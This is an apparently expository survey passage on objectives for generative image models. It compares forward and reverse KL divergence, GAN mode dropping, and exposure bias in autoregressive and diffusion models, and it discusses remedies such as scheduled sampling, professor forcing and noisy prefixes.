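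In high dimensions, reverse KL penalizes missing images as lightly as forward KL penalizes bad ones. Replacing 99% of a model's samples with static lowers its log-likelihood by at most 4.61 nats per image. A model that reproduces 1% of the data distribution perfectly and omits the rest has a reverse KL of $\log 100$, which is also 4.61 nats. If it generated only one of 1,000 equally common kinds of image, its reverse KL would be 6.9 nats, or 0.003 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10.

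### Huszár's argument about viewers

Huszár (2015), in *How (Not) to Train Your Generative Model*, argued that reverse KL is closer than likelihood to what people judge when they look at samples. The argument starts from a viewer with an internal sense of how probable any picture is, who finds a picture less convincing the more surprising it is. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of that probability. Huszár then assumes that a lifetime of looking has made this internal model accurate, so that it equals $P$. The viewer's average surprise at a model's samples is then

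$$-\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim Q}\left[\log P(\mathbf{x})\right]$$

Huszár starts from how surprising a model's samples, drawn from $Q$, would be to a viewer who knows the data distribution $P$. Minimising this surprise alone would lead to a model that always outputs the single most probable picture, so he subtracts the entropy of $Q$, which rewards variety. The result is the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q \| P)$. Maximum likelihood instead minimises $\mathrm{KL}(P \| Q)$. On Huszár's account, this yields poor samples because it favours models that can produce everything in the data, even if they also produce things that never occur.

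The weak point in Huszár's argument is the assumption that viewers know $P$. Li and Kluger shifted every colour value by one grey level, which added 1.18 bits per dimension under the best model they tested, or about 3,600 bits of surprise per image. Nobody would notice the change, so a viewer's sense of what is probable must ignore most of the detail that dominates $P$. The reward for variety also doesn't come from the viewer, who sees one picture at a time and can't tell which pictures are missing. The argument is a good reason to average over the model's samples, but a weaker reason to use the exact formula of reverse KL.

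Reverse KL is also impractical as a loss. Training provides only a finite set of real images, and if $P$ is the distribution over that set, any new image makes the divergence infinite. Huszár proposed a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence instead:

$$\mathrm{JS}_\pi(P, Q) = \pi\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M_\pi) + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, M_\pi), \qquad M_\pi = \pi P + (1-\pi) Q$$

The generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence has a weight $\pi$, and at $\pi = 1/2$ it is the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence. Divided by $\pi$, it approaches the forward KL as $\pi$ goes to 0. Divided by $1-\pi$, it approaches the reverse KL as $\pi$ goes to 1. A GAN can approximate any of these divergences by changing $\pi$, the share of real images in the discriminator's training. Huszár illustrated this only on a toy distribution, where $\pi = 0.1$ gave a fit much like maximum likelihood and $\pi = 0.99$ gave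 one that concentrated on part of the data.

### What GANs leave out

Mode dropping is a model's failure to produce some kinds of image in the data. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) distinguishes a generative model's ability to produce plausible samples (precision) from its ability to cover the full variety of the data (recall). Maximum likelihood effectively rules out mode dropping, because leaving out any training image would make the loss enormous. GAN training has no such penalty, so a small network can achieve high precision by using all its capacity on a few kinds of image.

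*Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) found mode dropping within scenes. It compared photographs of churches with images from a GAN trained on those photographs, and found that people, cars and fences covered fewer pixels in the generated images. A church with no people in front of it looks realistic, so someone judging single images would have no reason to mark it down.

In a more drastic case, *A Unified f-divergence Framework Generalizing VAE and GAN* (2022) trained one kind of model with two different divergences. On handwritten digits, the version trained with the Jensen–Shannon divergence produced only two distinct digits, both sharp, while the version trained with KL produced all ten, but fuzzier. On pictures of clothing, the Jensen–Shannon version produced two or three of the ten types. The two-peak example predicts this pattern.

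### Is the divergence really the cause?

GANs in practice don't minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The result holds only for a perfect discriminator, and most generators maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of using the textbook loss. *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization* (2020) worked out which divergence this common loss approximately minimises and called it the softened reverse KL:

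$$\mathrm{KL}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}P + \tfrac{1}{2}Q \,\Big\|\, P\right)$$

In the two-peak example, the softened reverse KL is about 0.34 nats for the wide fit and 0.13 for the one-peak fit, so it favours the one-peak fit, whereas the Jensen–Shannon divergence favours the wide one. Poole (2016), in *Improved generator objectives for GANs*, concluded that the practical loss resembles reverse KL and suggested that this explains mode dropping.

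Many researchers, including Goodfellow, had believed that GANs made sharp samples because of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. But in a 2016 tutorial, Goodfellow pointed out that GANs trained with an approximation of forward KL also made sharp samples and covered few modes. GANs also often cover fewer modes than their networks could represent, which reverse KL doesn't favour, because a model with room for five peaks has a lower reverse KL if it uses all five. Goodfellow concluded that mode dropping came from a defect in GAN training and that the reason for the sharpness was not entirely clear.

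The evidence about forward KL came from Nowozin and colleagues, who showed how to train a GAN with any member of a large family of divergences. Each is defined by a convex function $f$ of the ratio $P/Q$. The choice $f(u) = u \log u$ gives forward KL, and $f(u) = -\log u$ gives reverse KL. The discriminator becomes a network $T$ that estimates the divergence from below:

$$D_f(P \,\|\, Q) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim P}\left[T(\mathbf{x})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim Q}\left[f^*(T(\mathbf{x}))\right]$$

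Here $f^*$ is the convex conjugate of $f$. They trained the same generator on about 168,000 photographs of classrooms, separately with the original GAN loss, forward KL and the squared Hellinger distance (another member of the family). Judging by eye, they found the samples equally realistic.

This weakens the claim that forward KL itself causes poor samples, but it doesn't show that forward KL and the GAN loss are interchangeable. The right-hand side of the bound equals the true divergence only if $T$ can take the ideal form. With a limited $T$, the generator lowers only the part of the forward KL that the discriminator can detect. The discriminator may not detect that a kind of image is missing, and then the loss doesn't correct it. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* describes a 2017 result that a discriminator of reasonable size can't in general detect mode dropping. An autoregressive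 model trained by maximum likelihood avoids this problem because it computes the exact probability of every training image.

*Empirical Analysis of Overfitting and Mode Drop in GAN Training* (2020) supports Goodfellow's view that the training procedure causes mode dropping. Removing the randomness from GAN training largely avoided the problem, even though the loss and the distribution of noise vectors stayed the same. The choice of divergence therefore affects which errors a limited model makes, but it doesn't explain everything that GANs leave out, which also depends on the average over generated samples and the limits of the discriminator.

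### A PixelCNN with a different loss

Changing the loss of an autoregressive model is a more direct test for PixelCNN, and Ostrovski and colleagues did this with PixelIQN. Its network is almost identical to Gated PixelCNN, and training still uses teacher forcing.

PixelCNN's loss depends only on the probability that the network gives to the true intensity. If the true value is 120, a prediction centred on 121 and one centred on 250 get the same loss, provided both give 120 the same probability. PixelIQN's loss grows with the distance between the prediction and the true value. For each colour value the network receives a random number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and outputs one intensity, which should exceed the true value with probability $\tau$. This output is a quantile. Drawing a new $\tau$ for every colour value then generates an image, with no need for 256 probabilities. The loss for an error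 $u$, the true value minus the predicted one, is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = \left(\tau - \mathbb{1}[u \le 0]\right) u$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[u \le 0]$ is 1 if the prediction is at or above the true value and 0 otherwise. At $\tau = 0.9$, guessing 10 levels too low costs 9 and guessing 10 levels too high costs 1. The average loss is lowest when 90% of true values fall below the output. (The version used in training smooths the loss for small errors.) Minimising it brings the model closer to the data in a measure related to the Wasserstein distance that WGAN's critic estimates.

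| Dataset and network | PixelCNN, FID | PixelIQN, FID |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 15 layers | 65.93 | 49.46 |
| ImageNet 32 × 32, 15 layers | 66.4 | 37.62 |
| ImageNet 32 × 32, 20 layers | 40.51 | 26.56 |
| ImageNet 32 × 32, with class labels | 33.27 | 22.99 |

PixelIQN had a clearly lower FID in every comparison. On CIFAR-10 it matched the fully trained PixelCNN after about a third of the training updates, and on ImageNet the 15-layer PixelIQN beat the 20-layer PixelCNN. Ostrovski and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the likelihood objective, as well as model size, limits PixelCNN. On CIFAR-10 the new loss closed a little over half of PixelCNN's FID gap to DCGAN, which scored 37.11.

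PixelIQN's gain in sample quality points to another weakness of likelihood, which is that it penalizes probability on a nearly correct pixel value as much as probability on a very wrong one. The gain can't come from fixing exposure bias in training, because PixelIQN also sees only real prefixes. It isn't evidence for reverse KL either, because the quantile loss also averages over real images and never evaluates a complete sample. Ostrovski and colleagues present this loss as a way to keep the variety that GANs lose. However, the experiment changed both the loss and the output layer, where a single value replaced the softmax, so the loss may not account for all of the gain.

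### Training on both objectives

If maximum likelihood keeps a model from leaving out kinds of real images and adversarial training keeps it from producing unrealistic samples, a model could be trained with both. Flow-GAN, when trained this way, scored between the two pure objectives on CIFAR-10. *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (Lucas, Shmelkov and colleagues, 2019) explained why such mixtures were disappointing and improved on them.

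Maximum likelihood has been described as coverage-driven training and adversarial training as quality-driven. A model must put some probability outside its finite training set to generalise. Likelihood measures how much probability goes there, but not whether it falls on plausible new photographs or on nonsense. In a PixelCNN, only the network's design determines where it falls. A discriminator lets the model also learn from data where to put it.

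For the quality-driven part, Lucas and colleagues trained the generator to minimise $\log[(1-D)/D]$, averaged over its samples. With the best possible discriminator, $(1-D)/D$ equals $Q/P$, so this average is exactly the reverse KL. For the coverage-driven part they used a variational autoencoder's bound on the likelihood. Adding the two gives a loss that, apart from the constant entropy of the data, is an upper bound on the sum of both KL divergences:

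$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) + \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

Maximum likelihood and adversarial training conflict in an ordinary variational autoencoder because its decoder adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel. If the decoder can't predict an image accurately, maximum likelihood increases the noise to cover the error. The samples then look so poor that the discriminator rejects them easily and provides little useful signal. Adversarial training pushes the noise towards zero and leads the model to stop covering difficult images, which greatly lowers the likelihood. To address this, Lucas and colleagues put a small Real NVP, with about 1.4% of the weights, between the decoder and the pixels. It turns simple Gaussian noise into a much more flexible distribution over images.

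They tested each ingredient on CIFAR-10 with the same basic generator design. The GAN's likelihood is an approximation that depends on added noise.

| Training | Real NVP layer | Bits per dimension | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | No | about 7.0 | 6.8 | 31.4 |
| Likelihood | No | 4.4 | 2.0 | 171.0 |
| Likelihood | Yes | 3.5 | 3.0 | 112.0 |
| Both | No | 4.4 | 5.1 | 58.6 |
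| Both | Yes | 3.9 | 7.1 | 28.0 |

Without the added layer, training on both objectives gave sample scores between those of the GAN and the autoencoder. With it, the model beat the GAN on both sample scores and had a far better likelihood. That likelihood was still worse by 0.4 bits per dimension than with likelihood training alone, so the layer reduced the conflict between the objectives but did not remove it. A wider version with a stronger discriminator reached an FID of 17.2 at 3.8 bits per dimension. On 64 by 64 ImageNet, whose images vary much more, the model's FID of 45.5 was worse than the 36.6 of a purely adversarial model, and its 4.90 bits per dimension were much worse than the 3.69 of the best flow in the comparison.

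Lucas and colleagues did not apply this to a PixelCNN because adversarial training needs fresh samples at every step, and they considered pixel-by-pixel generation too slow to provide them.

### Direct Discriminative Optimization

*Direct Discriminative Optimization* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to use a GAN's loss on diffusion and autoregressive models without training a separate discriminator or passing gradients through the sampling process. The method starts with two copies of a model that has finished ordinary training. One, the reference $Q_{\text{ref}}$, stays fixed and generates samples, while the other, $Q_\theta$, keeps learning.

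The method relies on the formula for the best possible discriminator between real images and the reference's samples, $P/(P+Q_{\text{ref}})$. The only unknown in it is $P$, which is what the learning copy is supposed to match. So Zheng and colleagues put $Q_\theta$ in its place:

$$d_\theta(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{Q_\theta(\mathbf{x})}{Q_\theta(\mathbf{x}) + Q_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf{x})} = \sigma\left(\log \frac{Q_\theta(\mathbf{x})}{Q_{\text{ref}}(\mathbf{x})}\right)$$

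where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The discriminator is thus just a comparison of two likelihoods, and the method trains it with the usual discriminator loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim P}\left[\log d_\theta(\mathbf{x})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x} \sim Q_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\left(1 - d_\theta(\mathbf{x})\right)\right]$$

The first term raises the model's probability for real images, as maximum likelihood does. The second lowers the model's probability for images that the reference generates. If the model has unlimited capacity, the loss is lowest when $Q_\theta$ equals $P$.

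Suppose 10% of the reference's samples are shapeless, compared with 1% of real images. The best discriminator gives shapeless images a value of $0.01/(0.01+0.10)$, or 1/11, and $Q_\theta$ matches this when it generates them 1% of the time. If the two models are otherwise identical, this correction lowers the loss from 1.39 to 1.34. The same correction would improve the log-likelihood by 0.07 nats, out of about 6,400 nats for a CIFAR-10 image at 3 bits per dimension. The bits that encode texture cancel in the likelihood ratio, so the model's bad samples make up a much larger part of the loss.

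In practice, differences in log-likelihood between two image models can be so large that the logistic function saturates and gradients vanish. Zheng and colleagues therefore multiply the log ratio by a small number $\beta$, usually between 0.01 and 0.1, and give the second term an adjustable weight $\alpha$. This changes the target. For one particular value of $\alpha$, the best model becomes

$$Q_\theta \;\propto\; Q_{\text{ref}}^{\,1-1/\beta}\; P^{\,1/\beta}$$

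which overshoots the data distribution whenever $\beta$ is below 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, the shapeless images would fall to about 0.09% of samples, less than a tenth of their true share. Training stops long before reaching this target. Each round lasts less than 1% as long as the original training, and the improved model then becomes the reference for the next round. Zheng and colleagues note the similarity to guidance, a sampling rule that exaggerates the difference between a stronger and a weaker prediction.

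They applied the method to EDM, to its successor EDM2, and to VAR, an autoregressive model that predicts a coarse grid of image codes and then finer grids. They measured the "before" figures themselves.

| Model | Dataset | FID before | FID after |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | CIFAR-10 | 1.97 | 1.38 |
| EDM, with class labels | CIFAR-10 | 1.85 | 1.30 |
| EDM2-S | ImageNet 64 × 64 | 1.60 | 0.97 |
| EDM2-L | ImageNet 512 × 512 | 1.96 | 1.26 |
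| VAR-d16 | ImageNet 256 × 256 | 11.33 | 3.12 |
| VAR-d30 | ImageNet 256 × 256 | 4.74 | 1.79 |
| VAR-d16, with guidance | ImageNet 256 × 256 | 3.71 | 2.54 |
| VAR-d30, with guidance | ImageNet 256 × 256 | 1.92 | 1.73 |

The largest improvements, for VAR without guidance, are overstated. VAR normally samples with rules that discard improbable codes, and with those rules the original models score 3.62 and 2.17, so the fairer comparison is 3.62 against 3.12 and 2.17 against 1.79. The diffusion results need no such adjustment. Continuing EDM's original training did not improve its FID, so the gain did not come simply from more training.

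Zheng and colleagues attribute the gain to escaping the limits of forward KL, and the results are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. EDM's original loss already weights the noise levels for image quality, so it is only loosely a maximum likelihood loss. In every round, they also tried many settings of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and kept the model with the best FID, which favours their method on that metric. They report no likelihoods for the improved models, so any loss in coverage of real images is unknown.

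The second term of VAR's loss evaluates the network on images that the reference generated, so the network also trains on generated prefixes. Its improvement may therefore come partly from the new objective and partly from reduced exposure bias. *Beyond Token-Level Cross-Entropy* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two separate faults of autoregressive image models, one being the mismatch between a loss on individual codes and a score on whole images, and the other the mismatch between real and generated prefixes. Its method addresses both. The model generates a sequence of codes, then processes the same sequence again while the training algorithm adjusts the model to lower a Fréchet distance between generated and real images. This reduced the FID of TiTok-B-64 from 2.42 to 1.43 without adding parameters or sampling steps. Because the training loss was related to FID, the score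 is a less independent check here than it was for PixelIQN, which learned from a pixel-level loss and real prefixes alone.

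## What goes wrong when the model builds on its own pixels?

Exposure bias is the mismatch between the real prefixes an autoregressive model receives in training and the prefixes it generates in sampling, which include its own mistakes. This mismatch already appears in the formulas for the two KL divergences.

### The prefixes behind each divergence

Both divergences average the logarithm of a ratio of image probabilities. The chain rule splits that logarithm into one term per colour value, which gives

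$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{i} \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}_{<i} \sim P}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x_i \mid \mathbf{x}_{<i}) \,\|\, Q(x_i \mid \mathbf{x}_{<i})\big)\right]$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_{i} \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}_{<i} \sim Q}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(x_i \mid \mathbf{x}_{<i}) \,\|\, P(x_i \mid \mathbf{x}_{<i})\big)\right]$$

The forward KL sums next-value errors over prefixes from real images, while the reverse KL sums them over prefixes the model generates. If a prefix never occurs in real images, the model's prediction after it doesn't affect the forward KL, and therefore doesn't affect the likelihood score.

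Huszár blamed the bad samples on the training objective, not the prefixes. The formulas show that these explanations overlap, since reversing the divergence also changes which prefixes the loss averages over. Another reason the reverse KL is impractical as a training loss is that it requires the true distribution of the next pixel after a generated prefix, which data can't supply if no photograph contains that prefix.

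### One slip in a thousand steps

Suppose a model of 32 by 32 colour images matches the data exactly, except that at every step it puts a total probability of 0.001 on values that never follow the preceding values in a real image. Each true value then gets 0.999 times the probability it should have, which raises the negative log-likelihood by $-\log_2 0.999$, or 0.0014 bits per dimension. Results reported to two decimals would usually not show the difference.

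With a 0.1% chance of a slip at each draw, the probability that a sample's 3,072 draws all avoid one is $0.999^{3072}$, or about 0.046, so about 95% of samples contain at least one slip. Half of all samples have one within the first 693 colour values, roughly the top seven rows. The table repeats the calculation for other slip rates and for 64 by 64 images, which have 12,288 colour values.

| Chance of a slip per step | Cost in bits per dimension | Samples without a slip, 32 × 32 | Samples without a slip, 64 × 64 |
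|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.014 | practically none | practically none |
| 0.001 | 0.0014 | 4.6% | 0.0005% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00014 | 74% | 29% |
| 0.00001 | 0.000014 | 97% | 88% |

How much damage a slip does depends on the model's predictions after it, which neither training nor scoring covers. Two models with the same score in bits can therefore differ in how much of a sample their slips affect. If a model never recovers, an average of 69% of the colour values in a sample come at or after a slip. If it returns to plausible values within about ten steps, slips affect roughly 1% of them.

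Li and Kluger suspect that real PixelCNNs are closer to the model that never recovers. They argue that if one-level shifts worsen a network's score by about a bit per value, the network will also predict badly after its own slightly wrong pixels. Their shift test can't confirm this, because it shifted the values being predicted as well as the prefixes.

### Would a better fit remove the problem?

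If the model matched the data perfectly, its generated prefixes would have the same distribution as real ones. Exposure bias can therefore only enlarge an existing error of fit. In the example above, all the damage comes from the 0.001 that the likelihood does reflect. However, two models with the same fit can enlarge their errors by very different amounts.

Imitation learning theory gives conditions under which errors grow when a learner copies an expert's recorded decisions. Image generation fits this setting if we treat the data distribution as the expert and each colour value as a decision. In the older analysis, a learner that errs at a fixed rate per step can incur a total loss that grows with the square of the sequence length $H$, because it has $H$ chances to err and each error can spoil everything after it.

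Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the logarithmic loss, the one used in maximum likelihood training, can avoid this growth. They assume that the set of candidate models $\mathcal{Q}$ contains the true distribution. Trained on $n$ sequences, the chosen model $\hat{Q}$ then satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$D_H^2(P, \hat{Q}) \le \frac{2 \log(|\mathcal{Q}|/\delta)}{n}$$

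Here $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that don't overlap. The length $H$ does not appear in the bound. Any quality score between 0 and 1, averaged over the model's samples, falls short of its average on real data by at most $D_H$. In the slip example, the slip rate falls as images get larger, because each training image supplies more predictions to learn from. The bound requires that $|\mathcal{Q}|$ not grow with length, which is reasonable for a PixelCNN because it uses the same weights at every position. Foster and colleagues also trained imitators on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that performance did not worsen as the tasks got longer.

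The guarantee fails when no candidate model matches the data. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, constructed cases in which the best candidate lies within a squared distance $\varepsilon^2$ of the data, while maximum likelihood picks one at a distance of at least

$$D_H^2(P, \hat{Q}) \ge c \cdot \min(1, \varepsilon^2 H)$$

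for some constant $c$. Ignoring the constant, a best candidate at 0.0001 could turn into a chosen model at 0.3 on a 3,072-step image. They also proved that every objective that adds up losses step by step can suffer a factor proportional to $H$, including the objectives of methods that train on the learner's own states. A different estimator avoids the growth, but it requires min-max optimisation, as GAN training does, and they consider it impractical.

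PixelRNN looks like a case of this second kind. It scored 2.93 bits per dimension on its training images, whereas later models reached 2.35 on unseen ones, so a shortage of data can't explain most of its error. We still can't use the theory to tell how much worse its samples looked. Hellinger distance depends on invisible texture as well as visible shape, and with a gap of about 2,000 bits per image, it is probably close to its maximum before any growth.

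### Measuring the effect of a bad prefix

A direct test would compare a network's predictions after real and generated prefixes, but photographs provide no correct next pixel after a generated prefix. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, avoided this problem for text by training small models to imitate large ones. A large model can supply a reference prediction after any prefix, including one the small model wrote. The small model's accumulated error was greater on its own prefixes than on prefixes from the data, and the gap widened as the text got longer.

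In *REAR*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled experiment on an autoregressive Transformer that predicts image codes in raster order. A tokenizer turns each 256 by 256 image into 256 codes, each with 1,024 possible values. The researchers kept a fixed share of an image's true codes and let the Transformer generate the rest. In one condition, the true codes all came at the start, so the prefix contained no generated codes until the Transformer started generating. In the other, they were at random positions, so generated codes entered the prefix early. The tokenizer decoded both sequences, and the researchers compared the resulting images with the original using LPIPS, a distance between images based on the features of a trained network.

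Among images with the same number of true codes, those with early errors in the prefix were consistently further from the original, especially when few codes were true. This supports exposure bias as an explanation, but scattering the true codes also puts wrong codes throughout the image instead of leaving a whole region intact, and that alone could raise LPIPS. LPIPS also measures distance from one particular photograph, so a realistic dog in a different pose counts as an error.

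They also ran a simpler test that avoids that confound. They replaced 10% of the codes in real sequences with random ones and counted how often the Transformer's top prediction was correct. On unseen images, its accuracy fell from 11.8% to 8.3%. Random codes are cruder errors than the Transformer's own, but the test shows that a few wrong codes in the prefix noticeably weaken later predictions.

### Scheduled sampling

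The obvious remedy is to put generated values into the prefix during training. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio et al., 2015) did this for text. Before each prediction, the algorithm feeds the network the true previous word with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise a word drawn from the network's own prediction. Either way, the training target is the true next word. At the start $\epsilon$ is close to 1, because an untrained network produces nonsense, and it falls as training proceeds.

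They tested the method by captioning photographs and scoring each caption on two measures of its overlap with captions written by people. Higher is better on both.

| Previous word during training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|
| Always the true word | 28.8 | 89.5 |
| True or generated (scheduled sampling) | 30.6 | 92.1 |
| True or chosen uniformly at random | 29.2 | 90.9 |
| Always generated | 11.2 | 49.7 |

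Scheduled sampling helped, and it was part of the entry that won a 2015 captioning competition. However, feeding the network random words instead of its own predictions produced more than half of the CIDEr gain. Random words do not resemble the errors the network would make, so some of the benefit came from noise in general. On a second task, sentence parsing, Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether the method had reduced the mismatch or only reduced overfitting.

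Huszár proved that scheduled sampling has the wrong optimum. The proof needs only two symbols, $x_1$ and $x_2$. With unlimited data, the method minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, Q_1) + \sum_{z}\Big[\epsilon\, P_1(z)\, \mathrm{KL}(P_{2|z} \,\|\, Q_{2|z}) + (1-\epsilon)\, Q_1(z)\, \mathrm{KL}(P_2 \,\|\, Q_{2|z})\Big]$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the real distributions of the two symbols, $P_{2|z}$ is the real distribution of the second when the first is $z$, and each $Q$ is the model's counterpart. The term weighted by $\epsilon$ is ordinary maximum likelihood. In the term weighted by $1-\epsilon$, the network receives a first symbol $z$ that it generated, but the target is the second symbol of an unrelated real sequence. That target doesn't depend on $z$, so the best prediction is the overall distribution $P_2$. As $\epsilon$ approaches 0, the optimal network's prediction of the second symbol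 stops depending on the first.

Suppose every real image has two pixels, either both black or both white, in equal numbers. With teacher forcing, the network learns to copy the first pixel, so all its samples are correct. Scheduled sampling gives the network the real first pixel with probability $\epsilon$ and its own sample otherwise. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the network that minimizes the loss copies the first pixel with probability 0.75, so a quarter of its samples have one black and one white pixel. At $\epsilon = 0$, half of them do. The same problem arises with photographs when the network has drawn the left half of a cat but the loss trains it to continue with the right half of the dog in the training image.

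Huszár suggested that scheduled sampling won the captioning competition because training stopped well before it reached this optimum. Captions are also short, and in an image with many pixels the generated prefix has many more steps in which to drift away from the training image.

### Professor forcing

Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, avoided the mismatched targets. They ran a recurrent network on real sequences and on its own output, and trained a discriminator to tell the two sets of internal states apart. The network trained on the usual likelihood loss plus a second loss that penalized it when the discriminator succeeded. The second loss doesn't move the optimum, because a perfect model's output is distributed like real data, so its internal states match in both cases.

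In a network that generated vocal sounds, the recorded states after 500 steps occupied a visibly different region during sampling than during training. The mean distance between the sampling and training states was 22.8 with teacher forcing and 16.4 with professor forcing, so professor forcing reduced the gap but did not close it.

Professor Forcing had a small effect on likelihood. On English text, it improved the score from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character when the model predicted one character at a time, and made no difference when the model predicted one word at a time. On black-and-white handwritten digits, generated one pixel at a time, Lamb and colleagues reached a negative log-likelihood of 79.58 nats, close to the 79.2 of the more complicated PixelRNN. They didn't compare this with a teacher-forced version of the same network, so the result doesn't show how much the method contributed.

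The Professor Forcing paper did not combine its method with PixelRNN, because the method needs complete samples during training and PixelRNN generates them slowly. Even on text, professor forcing took three times as long as ordinary training.

### Noise in the prefix

A network can be trained to predict the true next element from a real prefix with random errors added. This requires no sampling, so training stays parallel. *VA-π* (2025) uses this approach for image codes and describes exposure bias as the divergence between a model's teacher-forced and free-running distributions. He and colleagues also used it, replacing a share of the codes in each prefix with random ones.

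Huszár's objection applies here too. If a quarter of the first pixels in the two-pixel example are replaced by a random colour, the best network copies the first pixel with probability 0.875, even when that pixel is clean. He et al. lowered the maximum noise to zero by three quarters of the way through training, so the last quarter was ordinary teacher forcing. Scheduled sampling instead moves from real prefixes towards generated ones, so its objective is most distorted at the end of training. Li and Kluger solved the problem by giving the network the image's noise level as an input.

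In the experiments of He and colleagues, the order of the schedule mattered less than the amount of noise. All the models below were also trained with an added loss that ties the Transformer's internal features to the tokenizer's representation of each code.

| Share of random codes in the prefix | FID, ImageNet 256 × 256 |
|---|---|
| None | 2.12 |
| 25%, fixed | 2.08 |
| 50%, fixed | 3.15 |
| Random, up to 50% | 2.05 |
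| Random, with the maximum falling to zero early | 2.00 |

The best schedule improved FID by 0.12, but too much noise worsened it by much more. Noise without the second change gave an FID of 2.18. The noise-trained Transformer was still sensitive to errors. With 10% random codes, its accuracy on unseen images fell from 12.3% to 9.0%, nearly as large a drop as before.

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RAE-AR*, found a much larger effect with a different kind of token. Their model predicts the features that a pretrained vision network extracts from each image patch. Each token is a list of 768 continuous numbers instead of a code from a fixed list. A wrongly chosen code is still a valid code, but a generated list of 768 numbers will nearly always differ slightly from any real one, and the errors pass into the next prediction. The researchers tested two changes with three vision networks. The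 first normalises every token to the same mean and variance, which makes tokens easier to predict, and the second adds Gaussian noise to the prefix tokens during training.

| Vision network | FID, neither change | Normalised tokens | Noisy prefixes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 15.1 | 18.1 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| SigLIP2 | 34.1 | 35.7 | 6.8 | 6.1 |
| MAE | 67.6 | 54.1 | 22.6 | 9.1 |

Normalisation lowered the training loss in all three cases but worsened FID in two. Training losses on differently scaled tokens aren't strictly comparable, but exposure bias predicts this pattern when a model gets better at continuing real prefixes but not prefixes it generated. Adding noise improved FID in all three cases, by a factor of five for SigLIP2.

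The improvement came with a loss of variety. With noisy prefixes, recall fell from 0.52 to 0.33 for SigLIP2 and also fell for the other two networks. FID improves only up to a certain noise level, then worsens. When Yu and colleagues applied noise to a model that fills in masked tokens instead of proceeding in raster order, FID started out much better and improved only from 12.6 to 9.7.

Li and Kluger's experiment, which changed both the training and the sampler, is the closest of these to PixelCNN. Besides measuring FID, they gave models the top half of real test images and had them generate the rest. The noise-trained model's completions looked more stable and realistic than those of a model trained by ordinary maximum likelihood, which suggests that the benefit isn't limited to images generated from scratch.

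### Guidance from the prefix

Liao, He and colleagues (2026), in *VPG*, left training alone and changed the sampling rule. Their method, Visual Prefix Guidance, runs the network twice at each step, once with the generated prefix and once with a damaged copy of it. It then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{prefix}} + \lambda\left(\ell_{\text{prefix}} - \ell_{\text{damaged}}\right)$$

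Here each $\ell$ is the list of scores that the softmax turns into probabilities, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Suppose only two codes are possible, and the network gives one a probability of 0.6 after the generated prefix and 0.5 after the damaged copy. With $\lambda = 1$, the rule raises 0.6 to 0.69. The rule therefore shifts probability toward codes that depend on the specific prefix and away from codes that the network would have chosen anyway.

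The method damages the prefix by replacing 10% of its positions with the contents of other positions at the same scale. Replacing the same share with random codes instead raised the FID of the smallest VAR model from 3.35 to 7.26, presumably because such prefixes are too unlike anything in training for the comparison to be useful. The results below are for four sizes of VAR on 256 by 256 ImageNet, and all models also use ordinary guidance from the class label.

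| Parameters | FID without prefix guidance | FID with it | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 310 million | 3.35 | 2.72 | 0.63 |
| 600 million | 2.67 | 2.28 | 0.39 |
| 1 billion | 2.15 | 1.83 | 0.32 |
| 2 billion | 1.94 | 1.84 | 0.10 |

The average improvement is 0.36, and it shrinks steadily as the models grow. We would expect this if exposure bias amplifies errors of fit, since larger models make fewer of them. But Liao and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ with the best FID for each model size, which favours the method. The experiment also doesn't show that prefix guidance works by reducing drift. Prefix guidance makes the network follow its prefix more closely, including any errors in it, and other forms of guidance improve FID without addressing exposure bias. On a text-to-image model the gain was slight, from 0.70 to 0.71 on a test of whether images contain the requested objects.

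### The same mismatch in diffusion models

A diffusion model also has to continue from its own output. It trains on real images with added noise, but during sampling each denoising step starts from the result of the previous one. *SOAR* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as exposure bias and trains against it. The method adds noise to a real image, lets the model take one denoising step, adds noise to the slightly wrong result, and trains the model to move from there to the original image. The original image remains a valid target because a single step changes the image only a little, whereas in scheduled sampling the model's output can drift far from the sequence it is supposed to predict.

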